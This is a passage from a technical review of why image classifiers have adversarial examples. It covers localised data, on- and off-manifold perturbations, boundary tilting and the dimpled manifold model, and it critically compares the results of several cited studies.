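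This is the firmest connection between geometry and real networks, because its only assumption about the data is that noise leaves the true label unchanged. However, it applies only to noisy copies of a photograph. For the clean photograph, the only evidence is that observations agree with the flat model. Strange pockets in the boundary are not needed to explain the errors, since a flat boundary produces both kinds of error. This does not explain why the boundary lies so close to photographs.

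### When robust classifiers exist

People recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble, so any argument that robust recognition is impossible must fail somewhere. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, trace this failure to data in which each class has most of its probability inside a region of tiny volume. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is strongest for data that spreads out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localised".

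Pal and colleagues first proved that localisation is necessary for robustness. If a classifier has an error of at most δ under every L2 perturbation of size up to ε, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). This is because a point is safe only if it is more than ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

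Localisation alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose every class has 1 − δ of its probability in its own region, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then a classifier exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε on every side, and these margins cannot overlap if the regions are more than 2ε apart.

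They give an example on the same kind of sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary separates the two robustly in any number of dimensions. For instance, a perturbation of 0.01 can push only the nearest tenth of the first class across the boundary. The impossibility theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because the unbounded density makes its U infinite.

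The two kinds of result are compatible because they assume different things about the data. Adversarial examples are unavoidable when classes fill much of the space, but a robust classifier exists when classes are small and well separated. Pal and colleagues' existence proof gives no general procedure for finding this classifier, and training might still miss it. They do build one for data close to a few low-dimensional flat surfaces, and on MNIST it is guaranteed to resist some perturbations that randomised smoothing, a standard method, could not certify against.

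### What happens at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised photographs are, using three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation and computed the box's volume. For the seeds, the average side length of the box (the geometric mean) was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. Each class thus occupies an exponentially small part of the cube, and that part shrinks even faster than exponentially as the resolution rises.

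These estimates are rough. Each seed class had only 300 original images, and the researchers made 100 altered versions of each to have enough points for the calculation, so the true classes surely extend beyond the boxes. Even so, with the seed boxes at the lowest resolution, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues would apply only to perturbations that change a typical colour value by at least about half its range, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. The inevitability theorems therefore give no reason to think that imperceptible adversarial examples are unavoidable for photographs. The measurement does not prove that they are avoidable either, because nobody has been able to check whether the classes are also far enough apart.

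Yet networks did become easier to fool as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with and without defences, using four designs and four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of images. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the generated pictures. For the seeds, the typical change fell from nearly 7 of the 256 colour levels to fewer than 2. The total L2 length of the perturbation grew somewhat, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values to change, so the networks became more vulnerable in the sense that a fainter change at each pixel was enough to fool them.

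Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label needed a mean squared change about two to four times as large as untargeted attacks, on average over target labels. The gap narrowed as resolution increased for images of seeds and food, though not steadily for the generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes in the limit for classes of bounded density, but their own measurements contradict the bounded-density assumption.

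An earlier experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the way networks are trained is one cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling an image's width this way doubles the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every classifier, but otherwise leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged. Yet ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks tolerated perturbations twice as large at twice the width, as predicted, so the ordinary networks' loss of robustness was avoidable.

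Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Dimension cannot explain this difference, because it is nearly the same for both sets. The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to the data, since photographs vary in more complex ways than digits do and their classes are probably less localised.

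Unlike enlarged digits, real high-resolution photographs contain fine detail that their small versions lack, and a network may come to depend on it. Network design could also matter. Shafahi and colleagues cite work showing that even untrained networks with random weights grow more sensitive as the input dimension rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect they measured comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

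## Whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold

Biggio and colleagues remarked that a classifier's scores are more or less arbitrary where there is no data, which suggests that adversarial examples may lie off the data manifold. This off-manifold hypothesis is popular, and several defences rely on it. It is hard to test because nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural images is, and because almost any change to an image moves it off the manifold.

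### How to approximate the manifold

Researchers usually approximate the data manifold with a trained model, such as an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image x into a code of k numbers, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image x′ that resembles x. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions, which serves as the approximate manifold. Generative models provide a surface in the same way.

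*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) uses an autoencoder to split a perturbation δ into an on-manifold part u and an off-manifold part v.

1. Encode the image x, then decode the code to get x′.
2. Change one number in the code slightly, decode again, and record how the picture differs from x′. Do this for each of the k numbers.
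3. Take all combinations of these k differences. They form a flat k-dimensional space that approximates the manifold near x.
4. Project δ onto this space. The projection is u, and the remainder, v = δ − u, is at right angles to it.

The squared lengths then add up: ‖δ‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖².

The accuracy of the split depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs pictures. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used k = 128 and trained on two classes, planes and cars. They report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between a picture and its reconstruction, while their ordinary attack needed a perturbation of about 0.30. The mean squared error they give for the same pictures implies a distance nearer 0.55, but that is still larger than the perturbation. The flat space therefore approximates the surface around the reconstruction, which is further from the original picture than the adversarial example is.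 An autoencoder also discards fine detail, so the method counts some genuine detail as off-manifold.

### What a random direction would do

Suppose δ points in a random direction in n dimensions. Rotate the axes so that the first k of them run along the manifold. Every coordinate of δ has the same expected square, so on average

‖u‖² / ‖δ‖² = k/n.

If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, lie near a 20-dimensional manifold, random noise has on average only 0.65% of its squared length along the manifold. The part of the noise along the manifold is therefore only about 8% as long as the whole. Finding that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold is thus informative only if they are closer to perpendicular than random noise is.

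A similar baseline applies to attacks restricted to the manifold. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, this restriction makes the smallest successful perturbation about √(n/m) times as long, because the subspace captures only about m/n of the squared length of the weight vector. They proved that nearly the same holds for a curved decision boundary if the curvature is small enough, and the estimate was accurate for the deep networks they tested. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the input space, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. If on-manifold attacks need long perturbations, the reason may simply be that the manifold has few dimensions.

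### Letters with a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and drawn at 28 × 28 pixels. The letter, the typeface and six numbers for the transformation determine each image. They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), for which they had to approximate the manifold. They trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images and used the results to defend four claims.

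They first claimed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They generated adversarial examples using projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then searched the FONTS manifold for the point closest to each one, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The closest point was almost always the original picture, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through an image and 50 of its nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

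Random noise would have given almost the same result. With six dimensions of transformation among 784 pixels, noise has about 99.6% of its length off the manifold, and with 50 neighbours about 97%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that attacks favour off-manifold directions. It does establish that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold. On EMNIST this is clear without a calculation, because the attack changes some background pixels that are constant in every real image.

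Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why attacks should leave the manifold. If a network has learned its task so well that its loss is constant on the manifold around x, the gradient of the loss at x must be perpendicular to the manifold. In a real network the loss is only roughly constant, so we would have to measure whether its slope along the manifold is small compared with its slope away from it.

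The second claim was that on-manifold adversarial examples also exist. To find them, Stutz and colleagues attacked the code z instead of the pixels, looking for the change ζ that solves

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ),

where dec is the decoder and η = 0.3. On FONTS this means shifting or turning the letter a little. On the other datasets they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a decoder trained only on 8s should produce another 8 whatever happens to the code. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and changed the pixels more. They were also meaningful: the attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. For faces, the generative models were too poor to produce realistic examples in most cases.

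Third, they argued that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that models make on an ordinary test set. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, closely on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also made the networks more accurate on ordinary test images, especially on FONTS when training images were scarce. On Fashion-MNIST, this benefit was weaker when the examples came from the learned manifold, but it returned when the researchers generated them with rotations, shifts and similar transformations instead.

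Finally, Stutz and colleagues claimed that robustness to ordinary attacks does not depend on generalisation in this way. As extra data reduced the test error, the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks. They concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. On FONTS, adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training when given about 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

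Salvatore and colleagues infer from the on-manifold examples that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. They are right that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, but on-manifold and off-manifold errors responded so differently to extra data that they may well have different causes. The invisible perturbations that made the subject famous are off-manifold.

### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

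Shamir and colleagues ran an ordinary L2 attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. On CIFAR-10 the average ratio was 5.59, compared with 4.9 for a random direction, so the perturbations pointed off the manifold more than random noise does. On MNIST the ratio was 3.68 against an expected 7, and on ImageNet it was 5.5 against 6.5, so on those two datasets the perturbations pointed along the manifold more than random noise does.

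They also applied the on-manifold part alone, which had only 8% of the full perturbation's effect on the network's scores for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. They took this as evidence that networks mainly respond to off-manifold changes. But if a function is linear and the attack follows its gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. From the ratios above, its share of the squared length is about 7% for MNIST and 3% for the other two, so its small effect mostly reflects its small length.

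In another experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected every step of the attack either onto the approximate manifold or off it. The table compares the resulting distances with those of an unrestricted attack. The expected values come from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard's formula for random subspaces with the same numbers of dimensions.

| Data | Manifold dimensions / all dimensions | On-manifold distance: measured | On-manifold distance: expected | Off-manifold distance: measured | Off-manifold distance: expected |
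|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 364% | 700% | 103% | 101% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 623% | 490% | 101% | 102% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 570% | 648% | 102% | 101% |

An attacker who must stay on the manifold has to move an input roughly four to six times as far as an unrestricted attacker, while one who must avoid the manifold needs almost no extra distance. If only small perturbations are allowed, most of the attacks that remain possible are therefore off-manifold. But CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacks restricted to the manifold did worse than attacks restricted to a random subspace of the same size. The on-manifold distances may also be somewhat overestimated, because the on-manifold attack took steps ten times as large as the ordinary attack did.

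The two kinds of perturbation also looked different. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part blackened the strokes that close the 8's loops. When it turned a plane into a ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold parts looked like noise. Some of this contrast comes from the method, because a decoder trained on digits can only produce changes that look like strokes. The resemblance to the target class is more informative, though it rests on a few pictures. On ImageNet, the on-manifold perturbations were too small to notice. Shamir and colleagues add that the choice of norm contributes to the noisy look, because L∞ attacks enlarge faint background changes to the size of important ones, whereas L2 perturbations concentrate around the object.

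*GeoDetect* (2026) finds similar evidence in a newer kind of model, CLIP, which matches pictures with text by turning each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial embeddings have more of their length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. The comparison is with clean inputs and not with random noise, so it is better evidence that attacks can be detected than of why they work.

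### Evidence that on-manifold attacks succeed more often

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks are more successful. They compared projected gradient descent on an image's pixels with the same procedure on its code in a generative model. They tested both attacks on networks with ordinary training, the usual adversarial training on pixels, or adversarial training on codes.

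| Data | Training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on codes | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on pixels | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on codes | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
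| ImageNet | Adversarial, on pixels | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, on codes | 0.03% | 27.53% |

For ordinary networks, the code attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, so these figures only weakly support the main claim. They are much stronger evidence that each defence protects against its own attack but hardly at all against the other. Training on both kinds of example gave 49.77% and 28.54% on CIFAR-10.

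The code attack does not limit how much the pixels change, so Xiao and colleagues also ran a comparison with a fixed L2 budget. They used the eigenvectors of each class's covariance matrix, ordered by how much the class's training images vary along them. They treated the directions of greatest variation as the manifold and those of least variation as the space around it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% under an attack restricted to the top 500 directions, 22% under one restricted to the bottom 500, and 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. They report a similar gap for an adversarially trained network, but in their text the lower accuracy is for the bottom directions, which contradicts their conclusion.

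Much of the disagreement with Shamir and colleagues comes from differences in what each group held equal. Shamir and colleagues measured how far an attack must go in pixel space, so they penalized long on-manifold perturbations, whereas the code attack was not penalized for length. The eigenvector experiment limited the length, but it compared 500 directions with 500 others and left out the 2,072 in between, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold dimensions with the 2,944 remaining ones. A network can be more sensitive to a typical on-manifold direction and still be easier to fool off the manifold, because there are far more directions to combine there. Shamir and colleagues' own MNIST figures fit this. The manifold had 2% of the dimensions and about 7% of the perturbation's squared length, yet attacks restricted to it had to go 3.6 times as far.

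The approximations of the manifold also differ. The top 500 eigenvectors span a flat space with many more dimensions than most estimates give for a CIFAR-10 class, so most pictures in that space are not natural images. The autoencoder, by contrast, excludes some natural images when it leaves out real detail. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines on- and off-manifold dimensions by the variance of features, which suits the eigenvector method and makes the distinction a matter of degree. For CIFAR-10, the results conflict even after accounting for the number of dimensions, because one group found the network less sensitive along the manifold than along a random subspace, while the other found it more sensitive along the directions of high variance. The different approximations are the most likely reason, though the two groups also used different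 networks.

Xiao and colleagues' theory supports a more moderate conclusion than their headline claim. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud and use a loss that divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. If the data has no variance in some direction, even the smallest step in that direction makes the loss infinite, so an ordinary attack always moves off the manifold. Adversarial training then makes the model robust to changes in the low-variance directions and neglects the others. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise finds that robust models are more robust to noise off the manifold than to noise along it, and that models with more of this off-manifold robustness have gradients that look more meaningful to people.

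### The codimension argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* how a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still have adversarial examples. They suppose that each class has its own k-dimensional manifold in an n-dimensional input space. To resist every perturbation of size up to ε, a classifier must be right at every point within ε of the manifold, and these points form a tube with all n dimensions. Natural images lie only on the manifold, so the decision boundary can come close to it in any of the other n − k dimensions without causing any errors on these images. The larger this number, called the codimension, the more directions there are in which an adversarial example can lie. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, by contrast, adversarial examples followed from rare mistakes on the manifold itself.

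In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a version of this for trained two-layer networks. Their data forms well-separated clusters in a few dimensions, and each cluster has a small random offset in the many remaining ones. Training builds these offsets into the weights, where they act like constants and don't cause errors on new points from the same clusters. But an attacker can exploit them, using a perturbation that shrinks as the number of extra dimensions grows and, in the L∞ norm, shrinks to zero. Haldar and colleagues predict that raising an image's resolution without adding detail makes networks easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues observed this when they gave enlarged digits to ordinarily trained networks.

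Adversarial training tries to fill the tube with balls of radius ε around the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that such balls cover very little of it. Consider a point at height ε above a flat stretch of manifold, at a sideways distance s from the nearest training image. Its distance from that image is √(ε² + s²), which is more than ε, so it lies outside the ball unless it is exactly above the image. With N training images and a manifold of k-dimensional volume V, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most on the order of

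N · (2π/(n − k))^(k/2) · ε^k / V,

which falls towards zero as the codimension grows. Take a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, with training images in a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the whole sheet. According to their exact bound, the balls then fill only about 0.1% of the tube around it.

They compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. Suppose two classes lie on parallel flat sheets a distance 2 apart, and a point lies between them at height ε above its own sheet. Let s be the distance along that sheet from the spot directly below the point to the nearest training image. A learner that is reliable only within distance 1 of each training image needs s ≤ √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs that image to be closer than the other sheet, which is 2 − ε away, so s < 2√(1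 − ε) is enough. Its training images can therefore be at least √2 times as far apart. Since the number of images needed to cover a k-dimensional sheet is inversely proportional to the k-th power of their spacing, the first learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many, which is more than 1,000 times as many when k = 20.

The result depends on assuming that the first learner may behave arbitrarily outside its balls. Real networks do better. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on perturbed training images, yet it withstood their attacks on nearly half of the test images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have shown that correctness near the training images guarantees little about the rest of the tube, but how much a network generalises beyond those images has to be tested by experiment.

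### When the true boundary is near

Some errors are forgivable because the image is close to another class. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) investigated how many adversarial errors are like this. Their Squiggles dataset contains 60 × 60 pictures of curves, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the true label from the curve's coordinates, so the researchers could recompute the label after any on-manifold change instead of assuming, as Stutz and colleagues did, that the classes have separate manifolds. Kindermans and Staats could also estimate how far a picture is from the true class boundary by looking for the smallest change to its code that alters the true label.

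A standard network, ResNet-34, trained on 66 million pictures, classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly. Its remaining mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the misclassified pictures, 53% were within a distance of 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary pictures. An on-manifold attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, and the pictures it succeeded on were also closer to the true boundary than usual. A pixel attack with an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The pictures this attack succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary pictures, and many of them showed a curve with an obvious crossing.

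Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. This is stronger evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis than any measurement of angles, because the random-direction baseline predicts only that on-manifold perturbations must be longer. Larger attacks changed the true label more often and tended to produce curves that were easier to classify. A gradient search can miss errors, so some on-manifold adversarial examples may have gone unnoticed.

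Kindermans and Staats then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the training pictures, which they describe as inflating the manifold to include the perturbed images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again near the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats attribute the improvement to the manifold, but Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary explains it equally well. By that formula, a network that misclassifies fewer than about 3% of the copies of a picture with this much noise should have its decision boundary more than 0.15 from the picture.

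When the images were twice as wide and high, the on-manifold attack was even weaker, leaving accuracy at 98.62%. The noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under a pixel attack of the same strength per pixel. Because the volume around the manifold grows so quickly, Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as images get larger. Earlier experiments had found noise training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

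## Why the decision boundary runs close to the data

The codimension argument explains how a decision boundary can pass very close to natural images without causing errors on them. It doesn't explain why training puts the boundary there when the same network could keep it further away. In the theories that try to explain this, natural data barely constrains where the boundary lies away from the manifold. The theories differ on what determines its position instead: overfitting, the random initial weights, small regularities in the data, or the slowness of gradient descent.

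### What training leaves undetermined

Take a linear classifier with score w·x and labels y of 1 or −1. With the usual logistic loss, each training example changes the weights by

Δw = η·s·y·x,

where η is the step size and s is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training input. Suppose all the inputs lie in a flat subspace P through the origin, and split the weights into a part along P and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it. No update ever changes w⊥, so it keeps its random initial value. It has no effect on natural inputs either, because w⊥·x = 0 for all of them, so neither the training loss nor a test set can detect it. But a perturbation δ perpendicular to P changes the score by w⊥·δ. The same holds for the first layer of a neural network, where the update to each unit's weights is also a multiple of the input.

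Photographs lie only approximately in a flat subspace. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so training affects the weights in those directions, but only weakly.

### Boundary tilting

A two-dimensional example shows how little such a direction constrains the boundary. Let the first coordinate be 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and let the second be close to zero for both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The obvious boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, at a distance of 1 from each class. Now rotate the line by 89°, so that it almost lies along the horizontal axis. The score becomes

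0.0175·x₁ + 0.9998·x₂.

A typical member of class A has a score of 0.0175, which is still positive. The classifier gets a member of class A wrong only if its x₂ falls below −0.0175, more than 17 standard deviations from the mean, so the tilted boundary causes practically no errors. But the boundary passes within 0.0175 of a typical point, and an attacker can cross it by lowering x₂ by slightly more than that, even though the nearest real members of class B are two units away.

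Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. For normally distributed data, they calculated the share of inputs that change label when the boundary tilts from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂:

(1/π) · [ arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁) ],

where r is the standard deviation in the low-variance direction divided by that in the other direction. If r is 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, but brings it about six times closer to a typical input. If r is zero, no label changes at any angle below 90°.

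Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. In their artificial images, which are noise on the left and plain black or white on the right, they replaced 5% with pure noise. A classifier can only guess the class of a pure-noise image, so the lowest possible error is 2.5%. They measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the difference between the two class means. A linear support vector machine with a penalty on large weights tilted by only 3°. Without the penalty, it used low-variance directions that happened to separate the pure-noise images in the training set. Its training error fell to zero, its tilt rose to 87°, and its adversarial perturbations became barely visible and looked like noise. A badly overfitted linear model can therefore fail much as GoogLeNet does, which answers their own objection that linear models have only visible, meaningful perturbations.

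On handwritten 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4° with the strongest penalty to 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest at a penalty in between. The weakly penalised models relied more on low-variance directions, but never on directions with no variance, which cannot help fit the training set.

A classifier can have low test error even when its decision boundary is extremely close to the data. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, the classifier's test error was only 1.5%, but its adversarial examples were about 10⁻¹⁸ from the originals, and even random noise could make it misclassify digits. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them.

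Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same defect. Tilting still plausibly explains how a boundary can be accurate yet close to the data, but it is doubtful that overfitting causes the tilt in deep networks. If boundaries tilted mainly because networks fit chance features of the training sample, more data should make ordinary attacks less successful, but Stutz and colleagues found hardly any effect. Networks trained on different images should also have different tilts, yet adversarial examples transfer between them.

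### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues offer a theory, the dimpled manifold model, of how a curved boundary comes to lie close to the data. In their example, all the training examples lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, in red and blue clusters that alternate like the squares of a chessboard. According to the model, the network learns a single, nearly horizontal surface that passes just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. The network labels everything above this surface red and everything below it blue.

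1. The random initial weights put the boundary somewhere in the cube. Suppose that it passes well above one part of the sheet, so the network labels everything there blue.
2. In the clinging phase, each red example in that part pulls the boundary down, while the blue examples are already correct and have little effect. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue examples pull it up. Nearly all the pressure is thus towards the sheet, and the boundary soon lies close to it.
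3. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends a little way down under the red clusters and up over the blue ones, until most examples are on the correct side.

The network's score also changes steeply with height. If the score changes by g for each unit of height, an example at height h above the boundary has a score of g·h, so a larger g produces the same score at a smaller height. On this view, the steep slope makes training easier because the network can give confident answers with shallow dimples, which are easier to form than deep ones. It also makes the network fragile because the boundary is closer to the data.

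In the dimpled manifold model proposed by Shamir and colleagues, real images lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the decision boundary runs close to it. An attacker only has to move an image a short way off this surface to reach a region where the network labels inputs that resemble neither class. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction of real images of the other class. Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain why networks can learn from adversarial examples with wrong labels.

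The chessboard matters because the network would have less reason to use the vertical direction if one straight wall could separate the classes. Shamir and colleagues mention a linear synthetic case in which the perturbations lay entirely along the manifold. They suggest that, for the same reason, the perturbations for MNIST, which a linear classifier classifies well, pointed along the manifold more than expected.

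### Evidence for clinging

To observe the two phases, Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, first on points along a line in a square and then on a flat sheet of points in a cube. In both cases, the boundary approached the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then bent gently to fit the labels. At the end of training, the gradients at the data points were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet.

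Shamir and colleagues could not draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so they measured the average distance from the test images to it while training a ResNet-50 network. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as the dimpled model predicts. But it was already small before training, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input space. Melamed and colleagues list several proofs that networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations. If the boundary starts near the data, clinging can explain only the further decrease. The average distance would fall in the same way if a flat boundary tilted towards the data, so the CIFAR-10 measurements don't distinguish the dimpled model from that explanation.

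Shamir and colleagues say transfer is the main problem they have not solved, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it. Their pictures show a sheet in a cube, which makes the problem look easier than it is. The sheet has a codimension of 1, so the only ways off it are up and down, and two networks with boundaries just below the same red cluster would share adversarial examples. For a photograph, thousands of directions are perpendicular to the image manifold, and their model does not explain why two networks would use the same ones.

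In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one when a perturbation of a given L2 length points along the first or the tenth of these directions. Without perturbations, their accuracies are 95.25% and 90.83%, respectively.

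| Length of perturbation | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 in any of the ten directions fooled the ordinary network on every image. The boundary also stayed close in random combinations of these directions, although Paiton and colleagues could report distances only where it lay within the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, it lay within that range in at least 40% of the combinations they sampled.

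One flat boundary could not produce this result. Once a search has found the shortest path to a flat surface, every direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the surface and never reaches it. With ten classes, nine boundaries separate the correct label from the others, so if they were flat, the search would find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary. Finding 50 such directions means that the boundaries curve, unless the search often missed the shortest path. The measurement therefore fits a surface that stays close to the data in many directions better than it fits a simple linear tilt, but it doesn't show how that surface arose.

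### Deeper dimples or less tilt

Under the dimpled model, adversarial training should deepen the dimples. An adversarial example lies just beyond the boundary, at about twice the boundary's distance from the original picture, so the network has to push the boundary further out to classify it correctly. Deeper dimples take longer to form and require sharper turns between neighbouring clusters, which could explain why adversarial training is harder and lowers standard accuracy. As the vertical distance to the boundary grows, the shortest path across it also runs more along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why perturbations that fool robust networks often resemble the target class.

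*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) explains the same resemblance in terms of boundary tilting. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary is perpendicular to the data manifold, the gradient lies along the manifold and points towards realistic changes.

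The two accounts imply different effects of adversarial training on the boundary's curvature. Suppose the boundary has the shape of a wave A·sin(kx) around the manifold. Its curvature at the bottom of each dimple is A·k², so doubling the depth of the dimples without changing their spacing doubles the curvature there. If adversarial training only straightens up the boundary, the boundary should be no more curved than before. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature around 50 images and found that the adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary than the ordinary one, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. This counts against the idea that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. It doesn't refute the whole dimpled model, because dimples could widen as they deepen, and the measurements don't separate curvature along the manifold from curvature in other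 directions.

### A theorem for data in a flat subspace

Melamed and colleagues proved part of the dimpled picture for a simple network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units:

N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ·max(0, wₘ·x).

The predicted label is the sign of N(x). The data lies exactly in a flat subspace P, of codimension ℓ, in a d-dimensional input space. Each entry of the weight vectors wᵢ starts at a random value with variance 1/d. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the wᵢ, while each output weight uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

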